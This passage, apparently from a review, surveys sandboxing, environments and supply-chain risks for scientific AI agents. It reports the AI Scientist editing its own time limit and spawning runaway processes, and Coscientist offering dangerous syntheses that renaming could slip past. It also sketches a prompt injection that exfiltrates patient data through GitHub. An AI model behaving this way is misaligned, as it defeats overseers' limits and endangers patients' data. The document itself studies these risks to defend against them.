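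In another test, Coscientist wrote valid code for a commercial laboratory that runs experiments remotely. When the laboratory ran the code, an air bubble entered the instrument with the sample. Boiko and colleagues saw this as a reason to develop automated quality control for such laboratories. The Docker container could not have prevented the problem, because it isolated only the calculations, and code that operates an instrument has to act outside the sandbox.

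ChemCrow, first described in a preprint also from April 2023, relied mainly on ready-made functions. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 tools, including ones that look up a compound's price, predict the product of a reaction or check for patents. GPT-4 received each tool's name, purpose and expected input, and called the tools in the usual loop.

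One of ChemCrow's tools could launch a synthesis on IBM's robotic chemistry platform. The tool obtained a synthesis plan and sent it to the platform for validation. If the platform returned an error, such as "not enough solvent", a language model adjusted the steps until the plan passed validation. The tool then prompted the user for permission to start. ChemCrow made an insect repellent and three known catalysts this way.

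Coscientist and ChemCrow are no longer current. Coscientist's developers had to build their own loop for running code and fixing errors, which is now a standard feature of hosted services such as Code Interpreter. Larger tool collections still use ChemCrow's approach. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) describes one, SciToolAgent, which catalogues hundreds of tools by the conditions they require and by their inputs and outputs.

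### Typed tools and free-form code

ChemCrow's chemistry functions are typed tools, fixed functions with declared inputs that software can check before anything runs. A typed tool for the hospital's comparison might accept a count table, a file of patient groups and the name of the control group. Before running, it could require every count to be a whole number, both files to list the same patients and the control group to exist. If the agent writes its own R script instead, those checks happen only if the model includes them.

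Typed tools are also much easier to approve in advance. Developers can test them, and the hospital can decide once which files each tool may change. Free-form scripts can't be approved this way because each one is new. Software can confirm that a script is valid R and search it for forbidden commands, but no checker can work out in general what an arbitrary program will do, so the hospital has to limit what the script can reach. Neither approach prevents all errors. Swapped group labels would pass every check in the typed tool, and Bran and colleagues point out that good tools are useless with bad inputs or faulty reasoning.

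Typed tools are easiest to justify for irreversible actions, where the safety check must not depend on the model's judgement. Before ChemCrow provides a synthesis, it automatically compares the requested molecule with lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, and stops if it finds a match. Coscientist relied on GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests. When its developers tested 11 prompts for illegal drugs and chemical weapons, without performing any experiments, the agent offered a synthesis for four. It rejected five of the others only after searching the web for more information about the substance, and the developers warned that changing the names could defeat this safeguard. ChemCrow's lists also have gaps, and a close relative of a listed molecule triggers only a warning, but the check runs without the model having to request it.

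Free-form code works better when an analysis departs from what the tool's author expected, as often happens in research. If the hospital processed half its samples on a different day, or sampled some patients twice, the statistical model has to account for this, and a tool without the right option cannot. The author could keep adding options, but the tool would eventually become as complex as a programming language and less well documented. A script also gives colleagues an exact record of the analysis that they can read, criticise and run again.

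When a problem fits none of its tools, an agent with only typed tools can stop, ask for help or use an unsuitable tool. The last choice is the most dangerous because the output still looks legitimate. ChemCrow included web search, a way to question the user and a Python shell for such cases. The shell made ChemCrow far more flexible, letting the model analyze data and train other models. But checks built into one tool do not apply to code in the shell, which can bypass them if it can reach the same instrument or database directly.

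Neither chemistry team ran the same tasks with both typed tools and free-form code. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports that human graders gave ChemCrow 9.24 out of 10 and GPT-4 4.79. GPT-4 had no tools in that comparison, so the result supports using tools over relying on memory, but it doesn't show whether typed tools work better than code. Without better evidence, it is sensible to let agents write free-form code for calculations on copied data in a sandbox, and to require typed tools for actions with effects outside it. OpenAI came close to this arrangement in 2023 by combining an offline notebook with plugins.

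### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist shows what can happen when free-form code runs without a firm boundary. The Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners built it to carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to a finished paper, for less than $15 per paper. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) supplied a small working experiment as a template. A language model proposed an idea, and Aider, a coding assistant, rewrote the template to test it. The harness then ran the code. If the experiment failed or took too long, the harness returned the error to Aider, which could revise the code and try again up to four times.

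The AI Scientist had what Lu and colleagues call "minimal direct sandboxing". In one run, the code it generated started the program again from within itself, and the number of Python processes grew out of control until a person intervened. In another, the code saved a copy of the model after every training update, which filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. It also occasionally imported unfamiliar Python packages.

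*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected AI behaviour whose authors include two of the AI Scientist's developers, gives the time budget as two hours. It describes the environment as a controlled sandbox, which is hard to reconcile with the original account. The environment may have been separate from other systems, but it was not tightly controlled, since one experiment could fill most of a terabyte and multiply its own processes.

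The harness had reported a time-out and asked for a fix, and a longer limit does make the error go away, so the attempts to extend the time limit can be explained without any wish to escape. Lu and colleagues do not report how often this happened, so the cases cannot show how common such behaviour was, even in 2024. They do show that a limit the agent's code can change, such as a number in a file the agent may edit, works only as long as the agent leaves it alone. A clear instruction might prevent the edit, but it would not prevent a bug that started endless new processes.

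Lu and colleagues recommended containers, storage limits and no internet access except to Semantic Scholar, the service the system used to search for papers. These restrictions work only if software outside the container enforces them. The harness can run a timer that the experiment cannot access and stop the container after, say, two hours, even if the agent has rewritten its own time limit to ten. It has to stop the whole container because copies started by the original process may keep running after that process ends. The host's kernel can cap the number of processes, and a storage quota can make further writes fail once it is reached.

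Such limits also preserve most of what made the AI Scientist useful. Lu and colleagues forgot to create a results folder in one of their templates, and in every run that produced a paper, the agent noticed the problem and fixed it. An agent can still make that repair in a container with fixed storage. The researchers only need to separate the files the agent may repair from the settings that control its resources.

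Later research agents have replaced the 2024 version. *CodeScientist* (2025) ran its experiments in a sandbox, with limits of 90 minutes for each attempt to run and debug the code, six hours for all attempts together and $10 in total cost. *Kosmos* (2025), which analyses a data set and searches the literature in parallel, can work for up to 12 hours, so a runaway process could do far more damage before anyone checks.

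## Environments with scientific software already installed, 2025 to 2026

The hosted notebooks of 2023 could not have produced the hospital's count table. A sequencing machine outputs millions of short fragments of genetic code. An aligner, such as STAR, works out where in the human genome each fragment belongs, and other software can then count the fragments for each gene. STAR is a compiled command-line program that searches an index of the whole genome, and this index takes up far more memory than the 1 GB that ChatGPT's sandbox had in 2024. The counts then go to DESeq2 in R, and many laboratories would draw the final plots in Python, so even this fairly ordinary study needs two languages as well as the aligner and its index.

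Lebovic and Huang (2026), in *How the Biomni agent uses high-performance computing for biology*, note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can require terabytes of reference data. They also point out that the usual package managers lack some biological programs, and that the requirements of different programs often conflict. If one program needs an old version of a library and another needs a new one, a single installation may not be able to run both.

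Reference databases are harder to version than software packages. *Biomedical Knowledge Composition* (2026) explains that a web developer can install an exact version of a package with one command, and the package manager checks that the files are intact. But a biologist who downloads public cancer data has to write a script, record which release it fetched, and check informal documentation to see whether any columns have changed. An environment that fixes the version of every program can therefore still give different results later if the data it downloads has changed.

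Developers disagree about how much to install in advance. The image for *BixBench3* (2026), a set of research-sized tasks for testing agents, contains compilers and general R packages, and the agent installs whatever else a method requires. The environment for Biomni, a biomedical agent from Stanford University, was instead meant to include most of what a biologist might want.

An environment may need to keep programs from interfering with one another and to isolate the agent's code from the host. Many scientific agents have only the first kind of isolation, often through conda, a package manager that gives each project a folder with its own copies of Python or R and their packages. Two conda environments can hold incompatible versions of ggplot2, but a script in either one can still open every file that the user can.

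### Biomni

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Biomni*, chose the agent's software by having a language model read 2,500 papers, the 100 newest in each of the 25 subject categories of bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints. Their abstract, however, mentions tens of thousands of papers. The model listed the tasks, software and databases needed to repeat each study. The team then kept 16 fields related to drug discovery and clinical medicine, narrowed the list to about 1,900 recurring tasks, and removed duplicates and anything a model could do with a few lines of code.

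Scientists and coding agents turned what remained into 150 specialised tools, each with documentation and a test it had to pass. Some are laboratory protocols and others run specialised AI models. For more flexible work, the team installed 105 software packages in one environment that runs Python, R and shell commands. Biomni therefore combines the approaches of ChemCrow and Coscientist, because its agent writes code that can call ready-made tools.

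The environment also includes 59 databases. For each large online database, the team wrote one function that uses a language model to turn a plain-English question into a query. They downloaded the databases that could not be queried this way and converted them to tables. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing from recent papers may leave out older methods that remain useful. Their procedure also measures how often biologists use a program, which is only a rough guide to its quality.

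Putting everything in one environment made Biomni slow to install. According to snap-stanford's *Biomni Environment Setup*, a guide in the project's code repository, the full set-up takes more than ten hours and at least 30 GB of disk space, and the developers had tested it on only one version of Linux. Biomni then downloads about 11 GB of data the first time it runs, though a later version lets users skip this. The developers still had to leave out some Python packages whose requirements conflicted with the rest. Most of the software also goes unused in any one task. In the team's tests, a task used one to eight packages and at most four specialised tools.

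The main guide to snap-stanford's *Biomni* warns that the program "executes LLM-generated code with full system privileges". The code can use the files, network and system commands available to whoever started Biomni, and the guide advises using a sandbox for serious work. It also recommends saving the language model's API keys in a file in the project folder, where the agent's code can read them. A later copy of the guide repeats the warning and describes an optional browser interface that accepts connections from other computers by default. The access code is also optional. Without a code or a firewall, a stranger on the same network might be able to give tasks to an agent that can access the researcher's files.

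The Biomni paper describes a container, but the public set-up script builds a conda environment directly on the user's machine, so anyone who wants to isolate the agent from the host has to add that isolation. Charles University in Prague has done this on its computing cluster, Chimera. *Biomni Web on Chimera* describes an Apptainer container with shared software and data sets that users cannot change, and a separate folder for each user's own data. Researchers also avoid having to do the ten-hour installation themselves. The university warns that Biomni still sends tasks, uploaded files and intermediate results outside the cluster to the model provider.

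Biomni became popular despite these difficulties. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 scientists used it for 100,000 workflows in its first nine months. Stanford University (2026) reported that more than 10,000 laboratories were using a prototype by July 2026, when *Science* published the paper.

### Separate sandboxes for separate jobs

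In September 2025 the team founded a company, Phylo, which now runs the hosted version, Biomni Lab. The agent there works in a sandbox about as powerful as a laptop, with common biological software already installed. Lebovic and Huang explain that programs that need more power or conflict with others run elsewhere, each from its own tested container image. These images range from several hundred megabytes to dozens of gigabytes. Reference databases sit on a shared file system that the containers can read but not change, so all jobs share one 6 TB copy.

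Phylo's agent searches a catalogue, reads a usage guide for the program it wants, and writes the full command to run in that program's container. If the job fails, the agent can read the log and change the command. Phylo chose this design as a compromise between giving the agent a fixed function for each program and giving it a cloud account to manage by itself. Lebovic and Huang admit that mistakes take longer to show up than they would with a fixed function, and that the agent may combine options in ways that make no sense. They consider the flexibility worth these drawbacks because a fixed function would block any use its author had not expected.

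Huang (2026), one of the same engineers at Phylo, reports in *Agent-managed sandboxes for scientific workloads* that even with this arrangement, heavy analyses in the ordinary sandbox were slow, ran out of memory or got stuck. Since April 2026 the agent has been able to create additional sandboxes, choose their processors and memory, choose which one runs each tool call, and delete them afterwards. For example, it could align 60 patients' sequencing files in six sandboxes, with ten patients' files in each. If one sandbox crashed, the agent would only need to repeat that batch.

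All six sandboxes share one network file system, so one sandbox can use a file that another has just written. However, the data isn't protected from mistakes in any one sandbox, and a script that deletes the wrong folder deletes it for all six. The new sandboxes also didn't solve the problem of conflicting software. In April, Huang still described choosing a different image for each sandbox and letting the agent build its own images as future extensions, although programs in the separate catalogue already had their own images.

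By October, Biomni ran large programs and standard pipelines outside the ordinary workspace, according to Phylo's *Point Biomni at scientific databases, tools, and packages*. A hospital researcher could therefore run STAR as a separate job and DESeq2 in the workspace, and Phylo offers a prepared workflow for DESeq2. The researcher would first have to upload the patients' sequencing files to Phylo, which the hospital might not allow.

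Other developers have built larger catalogues. *Bohrium + SciMaster* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Bohrium, a Chinese platform that packages scientific programs with reproducible environments and records their versions, dependencies and operating limits in a registry. Its scheduler sends jobs to cloud machines or supercomputers and enforces a quota for each user. These quotas, like a container's control groups, do not limit which files an agent can read.

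*S1-NexusAgent* (2026), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, presents an agent that can use thousands of tools in fields from astronomy to materials science. The agent identifies what the user is asking for, rules out irrelevant fields and loads only the tools that match the current step, so that the model isn't distracted by thousands of tool descriptions. Limiting the loaded tools is not a security measure, because the model can also write its own code. The paper describes the agent's sandbox as secure but gives little detail about how it isolates the code.

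### Claude Science

Anthropic's Claude Science, which launched on 30 June 2026, has a much smaller initial installation and stricter default limits than the public version of Biomni. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)*, the application uses the company's existing models. It runs on the researcher's own computer, and Anthropic asks for about 5 GB of free disk space. Anthropic says installation takes about five minutes, even on a remote server, plus a few more to set up the software on first launch.

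The application starts with two conda environments that the agent can use but not change. According to Anthropic, the Python environment contains common packages for numerical work and plotting, and the R environment contains the tidyverse (a popular collection of packages for handling data), ggplot2 and a package for reading structured text. When a job needs anything else, the agent reuses a named environment or proposes a new one, such as "single-cell" for data from individual cells. A permission card shows the proposed name and initial packages, and the user can refuse.

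By default, packages come from four conda channels, PyPI for Python, and CRAN and Bioconductor for R. For Python packages in a persistent environment, the installer accepts only prebuilt files from PyPI or the organisation's mirror, and refuses code from a web address or a local folder. If the newest version has no prebuilt file for the computer, the installer may choose an older one, so a researcher who needs a particular version should check which one was installed. The agent can also install a package for the current notebook session only, and the package disappears when the session restarts.

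The agent has no root access and can't use the operating system's package manager. If a program isn't available as a package, the agent can download its source code and compile it inside the sandbox. These rules stop an installation from changing the rest of the computer, but the downloaded code could still be unsafe. Hostile packages and the automatic building of environments need separate defences.

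On Linux, the application builds a process sandbox with Bubblewrap. By default the code can write only to folders where the user has granted read and write access, to folders that the application provides, and to temporary storage. Anthropic gives the same rule for macOS but does not say that Windows blocks writing everywhere else. On all three systems the sandbox is designed to block the user's home folder, apart from folders the user has granted and some that the application needs. Outside the home folder, the systems differ considerably:

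| Operating system | What code can read outside the home folder without permission | Temporary files |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | Most places the user's account can read, including shared folders and the readable parts of other people's home folders, but not drives under /Volumes | In a folder shared with other programs |
| Linux | System folders such as /usr and /opt, and selected configuration files | In a private folder |
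| Windows | Places that Windows opens to every sandboxed application, and the environment variables saved for the user's account | In a private folder |

macOS normally puts network drives under /Volumes, where the user cannot grant access, so a researcher with data on a hospital drive has to copy it first. On Windows, people often save passwords for online services as environment variables, which the agent's code can read. Linux seems the best of the three for a shared machine because it exposes the least of other people's data.

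The sandbox also blocks network connections by default. All the code's connections must pass through a proxy program, which allows access to package sources, a set of scientific databases and any addresses that the user or organisation has approved. According to Anthropic, the proxy always blocks a list of services that people could use to move data out, including anonymous upload sites and chat addresses that accept messages without an account. Users cannot remove entries from this list.

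GitHub is on the allowlist because some packages come from there, but code in the sandbox can also upload to it. An attacker could therefore use a prompt injection to give the agent an access token for the attacker's account and tell it to upload the count table there. An organisation that manages the allowlist can turn off access to GitHub. Individual users cannot do so in the application's settings, although a configuration file on the computer can block particular addresses.

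At launch, Anthropic didn't allow users to redirect package downloads to another server. An organisation can now use its own mirror for Python and conda packages, and the application then removes the corresponding public sources from the allowlist. CRAN and Bioconductor, which supply R packages, stay on the allowlist unless the organisation switches them off separately, so setting up a mirror doesn't by itself give it control over every package. A hospital that needs the R package DESeq2 could get it through its mirror from Bioconda, a conda channel, and turn off the direct R sources.

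Anthropic says its rules on reading files "aren't a guarantee" and advises users not to rely on the sandbox alone to protect sensitive files. The same caution applies to any process sandbox. Keeping the application up to date also helps, because new versions include fixes to the sandbox.

### The gene-expression example in Claude Science

Suppose the hospital researcher runs Claude Science on a Linux workstation. She attaches the count table and the list of patient groups to the conversation, and the application copies both into its own data folder. The agent's code can't open the part of her home folder that holds the originals. If she had granted read and write access to that folder, the agent would have worked on the original files and could have overwritten them.

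The R starter environment lacks DESeq2, and the agent can't add it there. The agent proposes a new environment called "rna-seq", the user approves the permission card, and the installer downloads DESeq2 from Bioconda with suitable versions of R and ggplot2. The starter environment keeps its existing version of ggplot2, which avoids an upgrade that could have broken another project. The agent should set up the new environment before loading the count table, because installing a package can restart the R session and erase its variables.

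The agent then runs the comparison and saves a table of results and plots. Whatever it reads from the files to answer her question goes to Anthropic as part of the conversation. If the patient file contains an instruction to upload the counts to an unknown server, the proxy refuses the connection, but the counts could still be uploaded through GitHub unless someone has blocked that route.

Named environments are available to every project on the machine, and packages added to them are permanent. If the agent reuses the "rna-seq" environment for a new study and upgrades DESeq2, a researcher may no longer be able to reproduce her earlier results exactly. Giving each study its own environment, with a name that identifies the study, would prevent this.

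The second weakness is that the agent's code can read the saved results of all her projects and the saved tool output of all her sessions, including the patients' data. If the new study uses a public data set with a hidden prompt injection, code that the agent writes for it could open the patient results from the old study. The file rules would not prevent this, though the network rules would still limit where the code could send the results. It would be safer for her to keep the confidential study under a separate user account.

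### When isolation gets in the way

DESeq2 runs on an ordinary processor, but many newer methods, such as protein structure prediction, need a graphics card. On Linux machines with Nvidia cards, Claude Science has a setting that lets the agent's code use the card. Anthropic warns that turning it on "reduces the default sandboxing configuration", but does not list which restrictions the setting relaxes. Some loss of protection is hard to avoid, because the code can then access the card's driver.

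The switch affects every session that starts while it is on, including those that don't need the graphics card, so it makes sense to turn it on for one job and off afterwards. The researcher can also send the job to another computer with a graphics card. Remote jobs need the researcher's approval and run outside the local sandbox, so their safety depends on how the remote machine limits them.

Charles University ran into a similar conflict on its cluster, where researchers submit large jobs through Slurm, a program that decides when and on which machines each job runs. The university wrote connectors that let an agent submit and monitor jobs and handle compressed files. The connectors have to start other programs through the cluster's system for loading software, but the Claude Science sandbox doesn't permit that. The university's *Claude Science SANDBOX on Chimera* explains that users must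 therefore choose between two versions of the application, one with the sandbox and one with the cluster tools.

Without the sandbox, Claude Science can access any file that the user's account can. It can also cancel the user's jobs and use up their allocation of computing time. Charles University's *Claude Science on Chimera* advises users to treat it "as an agent acting as you". The connectors have some rules, such as letting the agent control only the user's own jobs, but the university's *AI Interfaces* says they are not a general sandbox. Without the sandbox, the agent may be able to bypass the connectors' checks by running ordinary Slurm commands itself.

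The university keeps the two versions' settings and sessions separate. A cautious researcher could develop and test her scripts in the sandboxed version on a small sample of data, then submit the full job herself. This takes more work than letting the agent do everything, but it lets her check the code before it runs with her permissions.

The conflict comes from starting the cluster tools inside the same sandbox as the agent's code. If a separate service submitted jobs at the code's request, the code could stay confined. The service would have to restrict each job, because an unrestricted job on the cluster would defeat the confinement.

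### MadAgents and Magnolia

*MadAgents*, by Plehn, Schiller and Schmal (2026) of Heidelberg University, describes a group of agents that operate MadGraph, a program for simulating particle collisions. The whole system runs in an Apptainer container. It is available with MadGraph and the programs physicists usually combine with it, or without them so that the agents can install particular versions.

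The container mounts three folders from the host, which hold results, the agents' working files and PDFs of papers. The PDFs are read-only, so the agents can't damage the paper whose simulation they are trying to reproduce. Everything they install goes into a separate writable layer that persists between runs. In one demonstration, the agents installed MadGraph, found and added a small missing Python package, and then compiled ROOT, a large data-analysis program, from source. They didn't have to repeat this work in the next session. A faulty installation would also persist, but a user could discard the layer to return to the original image.

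MadAgents separates its installed software from the host's and can limit which host files the agents change. How well it limits those changes depends on how Apptainer starts, because the default mount of the home folder would expose far more than the three folders the paper describes. The agents also need network access to search the web and download software. The harness runs in the same container as the agents' code, an arrangement that Anthropic gave up in its own hosted service to protect access tokens.

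*Magnolia* (Jiang, Navet and colleagues, 2026), a computational chemistry system from Université Côte d'Azur in France, focuses on keeping programs separate. It gives chemistry packages their own isolated environments and lists them in a register. A short wrapper script prepares the right environment before starting each program. Software that simulates how molecules move and software that predicts how they bind can therefore use incompatible libraries on the same computer.

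The agent calls typed tools for the programs it uses most, and these tools return results in a standard form. Less common programs have only the wrapper script. Short jobs run directly on the researcher's computer as background processes, and those that would take more than 30 minutes go to a cluster. The separate environments keep the libraries apart but don't restrict which files a program can open. To protect the host, a laboratory would have to run Magnolia inside a container or another sandbox.

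The typed tools also miss some scientific errors. In one early set of runs, Jiang and colleagues gave a program settings meant for a chain of 5 amino acids when the molecule had 10. Each value was valid on its own, so the program finished without an error and produced misleadingly poor scores. The team then added a checklist for comparing the settings with the molecule before every job. The agent has to start these checks itself because the submission tool doesn't enforce them. Building them into the tool would be safer, at least for the mismatches the team already knows about.

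## Installing packages during a run, 2025 to 2026

Even a large image will lack packages that some analyses need. Biomni's developers had to leave some packages out, and Claude Science's R environment comes without DESeq2. Agents therefore install software during a run. An installation can fail, sometimes without an error message, and it brings in code that the researcher has never seen.

### From a package name to running code

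To install a package, an agent gives the installer a name, which the model usually writes from memory. The name that loads a package in a script can differ from its name in the registry. For example, Python scripts load the machine-learning package scikit-learn as "sklearn". If the agent requests a wrong name that nobody has registered, the installer returns an error and the agent can try another. If somebody has registered that name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets different software, which may be malicious.

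The installer then picks a package version, normally the newest that works with the installed Python or R. That package version may lack a function the agent's script relies on, or an attacker may have uploaded it an hour earlier.

Python's installer also looks for compatible versions of the package and its dependencies, and sometimes there are none. When the search succeeds, the agent may install dozens of packages it never named, and any hostile code in them enters the sandbox.

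The installer then downloads the package files. The download fails if the sandbox blocks the registry or the registry has no file for the type of computer in use. The installer can check each file against a hash, a short value calculated from the file's contents. This check detects files that changed during the download, but not malicious releases, because the registry calculates valid hashes for those too.

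For a prebuilt package, the installer mostly copies files into place. A source package has to be compiled or otherwise prepared first, and its build script runs with the permissions of whoever started the installer. This script is the first point at which a hostile package can run its code. The build fails if the sandbox lacks a required compiler or system library.

When a script imports the package, the package's code runs in the same process as the analysis and can open the same files. A package can also install a startup hook, a small .pth file that can run code every time Python starts, even if no script imports the package. An agent that installs a malicious package, notices something odd and decides not to use it may therefore still run the hostile code with its next Python script.

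### Building research software automatically

Much research software isn't in any registry. It is in a code repository with incomplete instructions, so someone has to work out which compiler, libraries and versions it needs. In *DEPLOY-MASTER*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) automated this work for open scientific software. They searched for tools in 91 fields, collected more than 500,000 repositories and narrowed them to 52,550 that seemed to contain a runnable program.

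For each repository, a language model read the documentation and build files, searched the web for missing details and wrote a Dockerfile, which lists the commands for building an image. A second model compared the Dockerfile with the repository and proposed corrections, and the two models revised it until it was stable. The system then built the image and ran one short command in it.

In one day, 50,112 of 52,550 attempts succeeded (95.36%). Early experiments with one model, relying mainly on each project's documentation, had a success rate of only 50–60%. Wang and colleagues credit the second model for the increase, but they also improved scheduling and memory management, so it isn't clear how much the second model contributed.

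Most of the 2,438 failures were build errors, such as instructions that didn't match the current code. Programs in R, Fortran and C or C++ failed more often than most, although at least about 90% of them worked. These programs tend to depend on compilers and system libraries that the instructions don't mention. This matters for biology, where many packages, including DESeq2, combine R with C++.

A success in this test means only that the program starts, so a sequence aligner that runs its test command but crashes on real data would count. The system doesn't cover programs that run across several machines and has difficulty with those that need special hardware.

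*EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test on a much smaller set of 54 repositories in seven programming languages. Of these, 21 came from a collection of reproducible research and 33 were popular open-source projects. The team listed what a correct environment must provide for each repository, with 2,108 checks across all 54. Some checks look for a file or a particular version of a tool, and others run the project's build or test commands.

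EnvAgent divides the work among several agents, which inspect the repository and the hardware, plan the installation, write a Dockerfile, read the errors and revise the file. Ordinary scripts run Docker and keep the logs. With four models, EnvAgent built an average of 43.5 environments that started, compared with 23.5 for the coding agents Codex and Claude Code using the same models. EnvAgent scored 62.02 out of 100 and the coding agents 24.19 on a measure that multiplies the share of environments that start by their average result on the checks.

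This comparison probably overstates EnvAgent's advantage. Cheng and colleagues asked Codex and Claude Code to write a Dockerfile, but didn't tell them to build it and fix the errors. The two agents finished in less than a minute and a half on average, while EnvAgent took 12 to 43 minutes. With Claude Opus 4, EnvAgent cost $10.50 per repository, compared with $0.58. Much of the gain may come from retrying after failures. Cheng and colleagues also deliberately avoided the strongest models so that the effect of their design would be easier to see. Current coding agents would probably do better, especially if told to test their work.

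The most worrying failures are in environments that start but are set up incorrectly. EnvAgent's best result, with Claude Opus 4, was 49 working environments and a score of 74.01, which implies that even the working ones lost about 18% of the available points. Cheng and colleagues describe environments with the wrong version of a package, and test suites that silently skip tests because an optional package is missing. A failed build gives the model an error message to work from, but if DESeq2 runs with an unsuitable version of another package, the agent may just get slightly different numbers. Running a package's own example and comparing the output with a known result would catch some of these faults.

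### What version pinning leaves open

Pinning a package means requesting an exact version instead of the newest. This keeps a new release of DESeq2 from changing an old analysis. But pinning DESeq2 doesn't pin the packages it depends on, so the same command can produce a different environment next month.

A lockfile lists the exact version of every package in the environment, including those the user never requested. Many lockfiles also record a hash of each file, so the installer rejects any file that someone has replaced. But if an agent updates the lockfile while a malicious release is the current version in the registry, later installs from that lockfile will include the malware.

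Lockfiles for Python and R packages usually leave out the compiler and the system libraries. An image digest covers these too, because it is a hash that identifies one exact container image. Two laboratories that use the same image digest get the same files. They may get different files if they use a label such as "latest", which the publisher can move to a new image, or if they rebuild the image from its Dockerfile, because its commands may download newer software.

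Even an identical image can give different results, because the host supplies the kernel, the processor and any graphics driver, and the researcher supplies the data. Calculations split among several processor cores may also add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Pinning an image by its digest also preserves its security flaws until somebody builds a new image.

Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measure such variation in *ScienceIDE*. They build scientific programs from a pinned version of the source code and, where the software allows it, build the same source a second way and compare the outputs. Where possible, they accept a new value c in place of the reference value r if |c − r| ≤ a + ρ|r|, where a is a fixed tolerance and ρ sets a tolerance proportional to the size of r. An expert chooses both so that harmless variation passes and a real fault does not. A hospital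 could use the same rule to check whether a rebuilt environment still gives acceptable values for each gene.

None of this helps if the agent installs a package during a run and nobody records it. The harness can save a list of exact package versions, with hashes, at the end of each run, which gives the researcher a lockfile for the environment that produced the result.

### Package names that models invent

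Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can find such a name by questioning a model, register it with malicious code and wait for other people's models to suggest it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes an early demonstration by Bar Lanyado. Several models had suggested "huggingface-cli" for a package actually named "huggingface_hub" (Lanyado gave it as "huggingface[cli]"). He registered the invented name with harmless contents and recorded 30,000 downloads in three months.

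The first large study was *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), which appeared as a preprint that year and at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The researchers gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. They identified the packages the code needed by reading any installation commands and asking each model to list the packages. They compared these names with the registries' lists.

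Of the 2.23 million package references in the models' output, 19.7% were to packages that didn't exist, under 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate at 3.59%. All the models tested in Python produced more nonexistent package names when the question was about a recent topic, which suggests a higher risk for research that depends on new software.

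To exploit an invented package name, an attacker needs models to produce it again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Most invented names (81%) came from only one of the 16 models.

The best recent measurement of how often models invent packages comes from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), which tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on the same prompts. Across 199,840 answers, 3.6–5.0% of package mentions were invented, depending on the model. The rates for Python alone were higher, at 4.4–6.0%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model tested, had a rate of 4.8%, higher than both Claude models' rates but within the commercial models' range.

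Churilov reported higher rates in earlier versions of the paper. They fell by about a fifth after he checked the names against the live registries and stopped counting correct import names, such as "sklearn", as invented packages. His method also differs from the 2024 study's, because he took names from installation commands and import statements rather than asking the models for a list. It is therefore safer to conclude that the problem persists in good models than that its rate has stayed the same.

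Small models that people run on their own computers invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found an average rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models. Giving the models retrieved information about packages before they answered reduced the rate to 11.5%. This matters to a hospital that runs its own model to keep patient data in the building, although a large open model avoids most of the difference.

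These studies measured answers to single questions, whereas an agent can look up a name before installing it. The installer also rejects names that don't exist, so most invented names only cause a failed command. Checking that a name exists stops helping once somebody registers it. In *Names Can Hurt* by Raj and Sahu (2026), a detector for invented names flagged packages suggested by local models, and half of the flagged packages were already in the registry as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

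Attackers don't seem to have registered many such names yet. Churilov found that someone had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names, about 1%, within roughly six months, and at least one of the 25 contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a malicious package under one of these names could reach users of several companies' models. More than half of the 104 differ from a real package's name by one character, so a person can easily miss them on an approval card.

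### Malicious releases of real packages

Checking a package's name doesn't help when an attacker takes over the real package. In March 2026, this happened to LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs use many companies' language models through one interface. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* puts LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month.

The attack started with Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. According to Akamai, the attackers exploited a mistake in the automated workflow of Trivy's repository and stole an access token. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the compromise of Trivy then exposed a token for publishing packages. On 24 March the attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that collected passwords, keys and files and sent them to a remote server. Three days later they did the same to Telnyx, a package for a communications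 service.

PyPI quarantined LiteLLM after 2 hours and 32 minutes, and the package was downloaded more than 119,000 times, according to the security company lilMONSTER's summary of PyPI's report. The number of affected people is probably lower, since automated systems can download the same package many times. According to the same summary, 40–50% of users had not pinned their versions. Anyone who had installed a malicious release had to replace every credential it could have read.

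Telnyx afterwards adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which replaces long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones for an approved build process. This makes a stolen token much less useful, but it doesn't help if the attacker controls an account that can approve releases. Hackers attacked LiteLLM again in October. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they used stolen GitHub login tokens to push and approve malicious packages, this time on Docker as well as PyPI.

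On 30 April 2026, somebody uploaded two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning straight to PyPI, with no matching release in the project's public code repository. Many scientists use the package directly to train neural networks, and it had about 311,000 downloads a day, according to Hopper (2026). The malware ran when a script imported the package. The security company Socket flagged both versions within 18 minutes, and PyPI quarantined the project. Hopper points out that automated builds that upgraded their packages in the meantime would have installed the malware even if they used a lockfile.

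Costa adds in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* that the attacker built the files on a different machine from the one the project normally used. The malicious code was only in the published package, so reviewing the public source code would have missed the attack.

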